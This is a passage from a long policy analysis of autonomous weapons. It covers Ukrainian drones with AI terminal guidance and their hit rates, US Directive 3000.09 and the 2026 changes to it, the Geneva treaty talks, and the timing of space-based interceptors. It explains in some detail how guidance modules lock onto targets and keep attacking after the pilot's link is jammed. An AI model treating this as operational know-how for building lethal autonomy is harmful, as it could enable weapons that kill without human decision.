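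The risk of debris depends on where a drone is, and the people following it are well placed to judge that. A clash with a Russian pilot is a different kind of risk because it could start a conflict between governments. Such a clash is plausible, since in 2025 NATO jets took off to intercept a Russian Su-35 fighter that was escorting a tanker Estonia was trying to detain. Pevkur spoke of drones when he explained the new Baltic rules, but Nausėda spoke of "objects that pose a threat", and the Polish change applies to foreign aircraft in general. Escorting still makes sense against a crewed aircraft, because its pilot can see the fighter and leave. The allies could reasonably let crews fire on drones and missiles without asking and keep central approval for anything with a pilot, but only if crews could reliably tell crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart by radar.

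## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack without their operator

Poland changed its rules in 2026 to save seconds, but Ukrainian crews who attack ground targets with drones usually have more time. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served on one such crew, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that an attack took about 15 minutes from request to hit in good conditions. The crews' main problem is that they often lose contact with the drone before it reaches the target, so Ukraine has begun to let onboard software control the last part of the attack.

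Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that explode on impact. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Russian troops put jammers around valuable targets, typically covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the link tends to fail as the drone closes in. Hills and buildings also block the signal when the drone descends. Larger drones can lose their connection without jamming too. The Bulgarian site Dnes.bg reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes cut the satellite link of the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone.

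### From the pilot's mark to the impact

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how one widely used guidance system, the VGI-9, works. The pilot must enter a code before the mission to enable the targeting function. The pilot then flies the drone towards the target area and, if jamming starts on the way, can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. Next, the pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The computer then steers the drone, and keeps doing so if the link to the pilot fails. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank.

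A similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, runs two algorithms at once. One tracks the target in the camera image and the other flies the drone. A neural network continually updates the target's outline as it moves.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack of this kind near the Russian border. Jamming had defeated two ordinary drones sent against a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. A pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, an American-made quadcopter with AI guidance. His navigator checked the camera image and a digital map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa flipped the switch that let the drone finish the attack itself. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether it harmed anyone inside.

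Lipa and his navigator decided where to look, whether the building was a target, whether to attack it and when to hand over control. The software determined the flight path and the exact point of impact, and had to identify the building in the image many times a second. Once the signal was gone, nobody could call off the attack.

An ordinary FPV drone that loses the link to its pilot usually crashes, ending the attack, much as a unit that needs central approval holds fire when it gets no answer. A drone that has locked onto its target for the last stage of the attack, which engineers call terminal guidance, continues even if the link breaks, unless the pilot cancels the attack in time. This is closer to command by negation. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because it engages only a target that an operator has selected.

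### Hit rates, numbers and cost

The most often quoted figure is that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS took it from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies rather than from a trial. Several of them agreed on the figure, but some of the companies sell the equipment. According to the same report, highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so for them the improvement would be closer to twofold than fourfold.

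Jajcay flew drones without navigational aids for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept his own count of the results. He found that 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded, or between 20 and 30 per cent if he included missions the team had refused because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. If guidance had saved all of those drones, and they had then done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have been about 62 per cent. This estimate is rough because guidance would also have prevented some of the pilots' own misses, but could not have saved a drone that was jammed before anyone had marked a target. Most sorties were also against targets that another weapon had already hit, which may have made them easier to hit.

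Ukraine's first large trial under common conditions took place in 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass, because a module that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The published conditions also don't mention jamming or other vehicles that the software might have confused with the target.

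Soldiers' opinions are mixed. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot known as Mex told Reuters that without guidance he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. A captain who integrates new technology into the brigade where Lipa serves told The New York Times that AI weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Another pilot, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The recent trial suggests that AI targeting has since improved somewhat against moving targets, at least in a simple setting.

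Guided drones were still far less common in 2025 than drones under full human control. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it contracted for that year. By the end of 2025 one supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules. That was enough to equip nearly 2 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drone production that year, which the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, puts at close to three million. Other companies also make modules, so the true share was presumably higher.

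Ukraine's use of these drones has grown quickly in 2026. The defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since January, but gives no absolute number. An unnamed defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute.

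The Fourth Law says its module costs $50 to $100. An FPV sortie cost Jajcay's team about $500, so even at the higher price the module would pay for itself if it raised their hit rate from 43 to about 52 per cent. Automatic guidance also shortens training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less. But a novice still has to recognise a target, because the module will steer the drone to whatever the novice marks.

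### Drones that look for their own targets

Some developers want the drone to find the target as well. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* reported at the end of 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, although some could already identify a target at the end of a flight without human help.

The better-documented systems leave the choice of target to a person. The Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets and the operator picks one, according to a source close to the manufacturer, who told Janes, a defence publisher, that the drone was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, says an interceptor that hunts Russian Shahed attack drones automates 95 per cent of the process, but an operator selects the target on a screen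 and orders the strike, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. An operator choosing from a machine's list may trust it too readily, as Patriot crews trusted their screens, but can still reject the targets on it.

Other claims go further and are harder to check. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, says its software can search for a stationary object such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. ZIR System told CSIS that its drones can find and destroy targets inside a set zone without communications. Its software sorts objects into types that include infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars. Ukraine has said that some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal, followed their planned routes and detonated automatically on detecting a target. Planners had chosen those airfields beforehand, and aircraft parked on a military base are easier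 to recognise than a truck on a public road.

Published descriptions of the Hornet drone differ. A Janes reference work lists "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement" among its capabilities, while Zhluktenko includes it among drones that use target lock, in which a person chooses the target first. Both may be accurate if the drone has functions that crews don't always use. Footage of a Hornet strike, described in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, shows a red square around a truck, but a viewer cannot tell whether a person or the software put it there.

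Russia is developing both kinds of weapon. The developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, say it homes in on targets that operators have already chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can learn a lot from the computer in a wrecked drone, but they cannot easily tell how much of its software the crew had switched on.

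Ukraine's defence ministry said when it announced the 2026 trial that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". RBC-Ukraine reports that military units will decide whether to use automatic guidance on a given mission. For attacks deep inside Russia, target lists come from the General Staff, according to an officer quoted in Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses*. Yet Fedorov has said that he wants to encourage "every stage of autonomy". The ministry's promise means that somebody looked at the target if the drone was locked onto it, but could mean only that somebody chose the zone if the drone searches for its own target.

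CSIS warns that modern AI models are black boxes, which makes their results unpredictable in combat. This is a practical reason to keep having a person check the target. The models' mistakes will matter more if drones begin to single out people. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall is among the companies testing software that does this, according to a press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026).

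### Orders for a weapon that nobody can call back

Once a drone loses contact with its operator, the only limits on it are those people set before launch. These limits function as standing rules, but the drone can apply only rules whose conditions its sensors and software can check.

| Limit set before launch | Equivalent in orders to a human unit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Where the unit may fire | The drone misjudges its position |
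| Time | When the authority lapses | The scene changes before time runs out |
| Target type | Whom or what the unit may attack | The software misclassifies an object |
| Abort rule | When to break off | The software does not detect the condition |

The most dependable limit is on time, because jamming does not affect a clock. A limit on area is harder to enforce, since the drone has to know where it is while the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones solve this by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target but relied on a map drawn by a human. Whoever draws such a map has to rule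 out every place where an attack would be unacceptable, without knowing who will be there when the drone arrives.

In a hypothetical attack, a pilot marks an army truck on a country road from 1,500 metres away, and the drone needs a minute to reach it. The crew has limited the attack to trucks, to 90 seconds and to a stretch of road that ends at a village. If the drone loses track of the truck, it must dive into a field. The link to the pilot fails after ten seconds. Thirty seconds later the truck stops 50 metres short of the village boundary, and passengers from a bus walk over to it. The drone hits the truck anyway, because it has not lost track of it and the attack is still within the crew's limits. If the link had been working, the pilot could have turned the drone away.

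The crew could have prevented this by moving the boundary 300 metres back from the village, but then the drone would also have spared every army truck that stopped in that strip with no civilians nearby. Suppose the scene changes in this way in one attack out of a hundred. Of every hundred attacks that continue after a lost link, the crew would still have wanted 99 and would have cancelled one. More jamming would lead to more attacks of both kinds but would not change the ratio.

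The ratio does change with the time since a person last looked. By mid-2025, NORDA's module could lock on from 2,000 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 72 seconds. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 200 km/h before it starts searching acts on a decision at least an hour old. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a flight that long could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the target area for some time.

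Even in the last minute of an attack, a tracker that follows a soldier's outline will keep following it after he raises his hands, unless its designers have trained it to recognise surrender. It may also jump from one vehicle to another that looks similar. NORDA showed The New York Times a drone that chased a car for half an hour, but the car was alone among fields in daylight. During the same demonstration, the pilot turned the camera towards the van he was sitting in, and the system briefly gave him the option of locking on to it before he steered away.

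### Jamming as a veto

Artillery crews have never been able to recall a shell, so a minute without control is hardly new in war. But a shell lands where the crew aimed it, while a guided drone can follow a moving truck from an empty road to a crowded one. The drone's crew approves the target without knowing where the explosion will be, so a limit on where it can strike matters more for the drone than for a shell.

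Requiring a live link until impact also lets a Russian unit with a jammer stop attacks on itself, whether or not they are lawful. Jamming best protects command posts, artillery and air defences, where civilians are least likely to be. This is a strong argument for letting a locked drone continue, since the link fails most often where recalling the drone would be least useful. The argument is weaker for the Hornet's attacks on supply routes, where an army van may look much like any other van.

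A live link lets a pilot call off an attack, but this protects people only if the pilot is willing to do it. Russian pilots watching through their drones' cameras have attacked people who were obviously civilians so often that the practice is called a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

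The case against delegation is that even a conscientious pilot can no longer withdraw the order, and that it is a small step to drones that don't need a pilot to mark the target. Those drones would need better recognition software, which several companies are already developing, but no new airframe or explosive. Many Ukrainian systems with a human override are cheap, and The New York Times notes that skilled programmers anywhere could copy and modify them. "I think we created the monster," Nazar Bigun, the physicist who co-founded NORDA, told the newspaper.

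On short flights, crews can also defeat jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands and which no jammer can affect. Jajcay, who had not used these drones himself, wrote in 2025 that one with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone, that the cable could snag, and that several operators he knew resisted flying them. A guidance module adds perhaps a fifth to the cost of a sortie. Price is therefore part of the reason for delegating the end of an attack, since within cable range a crew could often keep control until impact by paying several hundred dollars more.

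## United States rules for weapons that choose their own targets

The American armed forces have had a standing rule on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), allows weapons that choose their own targets, provided that commanders and operators can still exercise judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most such weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. In 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update, and a Senate committee tried to turn much of the directive into law.

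### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but if it is operator-supervised, an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. For a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects individual targets or "specific target groups".

A semi-autonomous weapon may still search for possible targets and show them to an operator, time the shot, and steer to the target by itself. Missiles whose seekers switch on only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seekers will find only the chosen target.

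A specific target group is, for example, a particular formation of tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow the group must be, and whether "any armored vehicle" might qualify. The directive is clearer on this than the article suggests, because its glossary rules out general classes of target and even a particular model of tank. The article also gives a harder example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt for single tanks nearby are attacking the group the commander chose or choosing their own targets.

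A weapon's category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The difference between the two categories may therefore be only a software setting. As a safeguard, the directive requires a weapon with both modes to have the approvals for an autonomous weapon unless an exemption applies. Combatant commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon to go beyond the exemptions without specific approval. An officer who switched on an unapproved mode during a battle would be acting without authorisation, even if every shot hit a legitimate target.

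### Human judgment and limits on time and area

Weapons in every category must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason, but the vagueness leaves outsiders with little basis for saying that a weapon breaks the rule. An officer can also exercise judgment well before the weapon fires. An officer who chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then activates the weapon, has arguably met the standard without knowing what the weapon will hit.

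The rule on time and area is more precise. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. It therefore has delegated authority within those limits and needs approval to go beyond them. A drone that has lost its link cannot request approval, so it may continue only until it reaches the limit. In the earlier example of the army truck that stops beside a village, the drone would have complied with this rule and still hit the bus passengers, because the crew had drawn the boundary too close to the houses.

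The drafters also worried about late action. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. It gives no figure for "acceptable". In the earlier arithmetic, a unit that never fired did best when real attacks were rare enough, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful shots to accept in return for a working defence. The directive leaves that decision to the people who review each weapon.

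The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Software that proposes targets to a headquarters probably falls in that last group, although Just Security notes that AI already automates or advises on such steps in the war with Iran. If an officer accepts a target from the software's list and orders a missile strike on it, the missile counts as a weapon with a human-selected target, even if the officer reviewed the target only briefly.

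### Senior review and the exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The armed forces need a second approval before they field it, for which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the armed forces later substantially change the algorithms, intended targets or intended environment, the weapon needs a new review.

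In this review, officials centrally approve a type of weapon months or years before anyone fires it, so the approval does not slow decisions in battle. People can also still change the criteria in the software at that stage. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need, and several kinds of weapon are exempt from it.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
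|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No |
| Operator-supervised, for local defence of bases with people in them or of crewed platforms, against materiel | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | No |
| Operator-supervised, for defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against materiel | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | The weapon | No |
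| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, twice |

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or large enough to saturate a defence. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits this exemption well, so the directive exempts from senior review the kind of weapon that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. There is a good argument for the exemption, since these defences have the least time to respond and the most lives depend on them, and they still have to pass testing and a legal review. But senior reviewers could have asked about Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles, which the British inquiry criticised after the loss of the Tornado.

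The case for exempting weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is weaker, because losing a robot boat costs money, while a wrongful shot can still kill people. In the earlier model's terms, H is much smaller and W is the same, so the armed forces ought to be slower to let a machine fire. Limiting these weapons to materiel targets protects people only partly, because "materiel" normally includes aircraft and vehicles, which may have crews.

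### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which governs how American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg obtained the text in June, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would operate under command by negation, with software as the subordinate. The doctrine also contains the sentence about "completely autonomous systems" that Life.ru quoted at second hand.

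These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting and do not authorise anyone to use such systems now. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

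On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update has to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine presumably cannot be part of it. It does not specify whether the update should tighten or loosen the senior review. Its general policy is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI that people can monitor and correct.

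The Pentagon does not seem to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. Unless it has issued one without announcing it, the 2023 text still applies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would write the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law, along with requirements meant to clarify the phrase. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safes that let people take manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft also includes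 the ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

How strict the requirement for ways to intervene is depends on how long the method has to work. If it has to work until impact, the law would rule out any drone that carries on after jamming cuts its link, even if a person chose the target. If an abort function that works only while the link lasts is enough, nearly every current design would comply.

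The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because no one can estimate an error rate well from disasters alone. After 2003, investigators could count the Patriot engagements that killed people, but the false tracks that crews caught in time are much harder to count. However, the office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions is poorly placed to do more, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

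None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, Williams (2026) reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Negotiators were still working on a common text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and the war with Iran.

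On 28 September Hegseth signed a Pentagon memo to speed up approvals of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, legal reviews should take ten days, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. A corrected copy followed on 5 November. Under it, officials are to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

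The department says the memo does not change the rules on operational use. A base commander may therefore receive a jammer sooner but needs the same authority as before to switch it on. But the memo makes refusing a request more trouble than granting one, since accounts of it mention a signed explanation only for refusals. That is a reasonable correction if officials were blocking equipment because delay had no consequences for them. It also resembles the Navy's response to the attack on *Stark*, which stressed the failure that had just happened.

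Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A memo of 30 November set dates of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and 7 January for nominating a commander. A new combatant command needs authorisation by law, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress does not act, the planners wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Support for the command in the defence bill looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*, although the Senate committee had recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June.

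The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, and the published description does not mention who may authorise them to fire. The command could still influence that question, because a four-star officer whose success depends on fielding autonomous weapons may want senior reviews to be shorter.

### The Geneva talks

American policy binds only American forces, and a later administration can rewrite it. More than a hundred governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

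The members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

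The conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are defensible, because the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, and the governments that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028.

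The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that directly target people. Directive 3000.09 bans neither kind, though its testing rules and its limits on time and area address unpredictability. No lethal autonomous weapon aimed at people qualifies for an exemption from review by three officials, but they could approve such a weapon, or the Deputy Secretary could waive the review.

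### Interceptors in orbit

The argument for delegating to a machine is strongest where a person has almost no time to decide, and few planned weapons would leave less time than interceptors in space. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop these interceptors, which could hit a long-range missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. They belong to a missile defence programme called Golden Dome. Legal 500 reports that the administration requested $17.5 billion for the programme in a part of its budget that needs a separate bill, so the programme's funding was also uncertain in November.

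In *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (2003), a study group of the American Physical Society put the boost phase of an intercontinental missile at about 170 seconds with solid fuel and 240 seconds with liquid fuel. Satellites would need roughly 45 seconds to detect and track the solid-fuel missile well enough to fire at it, and 65 seconds for the liquid-fuel one. Both the human decision and the interceptor's flight have to fit in the remaining time.

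The table below adds one invented number, an average interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second, to show how far an interceptor could reach before the engines stop.

| | Solid-fuel missile | Liquid-fuel missile |
|---|---|---|
| Boost phase | 170 s | 240 s |
| Detection and tracking | 45 s | 65 s |
| Left for decision and flight | 125 s | 175 s |
| Reach with no time for a decision | 500 km | 700 km |
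| Reach after a 30-second decision | 380 km | 580 km |
| Reach after a 60-second decision | 260 km | 460 km |

Interceptors in low orbit are always moving around the Earth, so the defender needs enough of them to keep at least one within reach of the launch site at all times. Time spent on a decision shortens that reach, and the number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the reach. Against a solid-fuel missile, allowing 30 seconds for a decision would take about 1.7 times as many interceptors as allowing none, and allowing 60 seconds would take about 3.7 times as many. Against a liquid-fuel missile, the ratios are about 1.5 and 2.3. These ratios do not depend on the interceptors' assumed speed. The real figures would be higher, because an interceptor needs time to accelerate and has to hit the missile some seconds before its engines stop, or the warhead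 may still fall on people.

The government can therefore give a person time to decide, but doing so is expensive. The study group estimated that stopping even one missile would take a thousand or more interceptors in orbit, and allowing half a minute for a human decision could add hundreds more. If the government paid only for the smallest workable constellation, it would in effect take the decision away from people, perhaps without anyone having debated the budget as a question of human control.

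The time available would also vary from one launch to the next. If an interceptor were 200 kilometres from the point where it could hit a solid-fuel missile, its flight would take 50 seconds, leaving 75 seconds for a decision. If the nearest interceptor were 500 kilometres away, there would be no time left to decide. Software could calculate the last useful moment to fire and wait until then for an answer. The designers would still have to decide whether, if no answer comes, the software holds fire, which would amount to central approval, or fires, which would amount to command by negation.

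In peacetime, holding fire looks like the better default. Nearly all the large rockets that satellites detect are carrying spacecraft or taking part in tests, so p in the earlier model is tiny. A wrongful shot could destroy a Russian test missile or a Chinese spacecraft with a crew, and start the war that the system is meant to prevent. But a missed attack could destroy a city, which is a far larger H than the loss of a ship. During a crisis, p may rise enough to justify making firing the default. A president could then switch on the authority to fire, much as Soviet leaders were meant to switch on Perimeter, and switch it off afterwards.

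The authority to fire the existing ground-based interceptors comes from the President, but they aim at warheads midway through a flight of about half an hour, so officers have some minutes to consult. In the boost phase, it would be very hard to reach a president and explain the situation in 75 seconds, so he would have to delegate the authority in advance. The rule for the ground-based system does not settle whether he would delegate it to an officer at a console or to software. The Pentagon's assurance to Bloomberg, taken literally, would require a person to approve each shot, but the official who gave it was describing the systems of 2026.

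Directive 3000.09 would apply, since it covers weapons on any platform, including those in space. An interceptor would be semi-autonomous if it waited for an officer to choose the target missile, and autonomous if it fired by default. The exemption for defensive systems probably would not cover the autonomous version, because it is limited to local defence of bases and crewed platforms, and this system would defend a continent. An official might argue otherwise, since the directive's flow chart leaves out the word "local".

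### Controlling each shot or setting limits in advance

The Pentagon's case for more autonomy rests on speed and on what rivals are doing. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promises to keep the American military ahead of them. The argument from speed is convincing for missile defence but much weaker for many of the strikes that the targeting doctrine covers, which staffs may plan hours or days ahead. Weeks before it approved the doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent such errors, for example by checking proposed targets against public maps and referring anything odd to a person. Such checks would improve the decision while leaving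 it to a person.

A treaty could in principle restrain Russia and China, as well as the United States, from letting machines choose targets, but the United States and Russia both opposed binding rules in Geneva. Sceptics can reply that nobody could verify such a treaty, because the difference between a legal and an illegal weapon may be a software setting. Campaigners answer that waiting lets the weapons become established. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly warned that the weapons could kill people unlawfully and that commanders could escape responsibility for those deaths.

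American critics disagree mainly about who should set the limits. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the memorandum places accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The privacy group EPIC objects that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Several Democratic senators have introduced bills because they want Congress to write the limits. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. NSPM-11 now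 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the debate relies on the wrong idea of control. They object to "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use, because it assumes an operator who watches the weapon and can step in. An enemy can jam the link this requires, and waiting for the operator slows the machine down. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them, as a human subordinate does under mission command. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, whose version was more formal. She compared the commander's instructions to an advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what doctors may do if the patient can no longer decide.

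The proposal describes fairly well what already happens when a crew sends a drone into an area with jammers, and it focuses on the orders, which people can still improve. But Hepworth and colleagues' own table of mission command principles lists mutual trust as not applicable to machines, and shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. That is a problem, since armies let junior officers decide alone largely because those officers understand the purpose of an order and can hold back when following it would defeat that purpose. Polish crews did this when they held fire on the Russian drone in November 2026. A machine without that understanding can follow only the limits it is given, so its commander has to foresee every case in which it should not fire.

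Devitt's version is more realistic because it requires specific instructions from the commander and does not rely on the machine to infer what the commander wanted. It suits a weapon with a narrow task, such as stopping missiles over the sea, far better than one that searches a town for vehicles.

Hepworth and colleagues also reject the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. This is true, but in the Tornado case the chain was so long that nobody had to answer for all of it. The directive's senior review would at least make three identifiable people responsible for approving a new weapon, unless the weapon is exempt.

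## Wargames and experiments on delegating to machines

No war has yet shown what happens when both sides leave much of the decision to use force to machines, so researchers study invented crises. People play the governments or commanders in wargames, while AI models play them in some simulations. In survey experiments, people read slightly different versions of the same story, and researchers see which details change their answers.

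### A crisis at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the region's dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. The human players decided how autonomous their systems would be, and during the conflict they changed those settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert.

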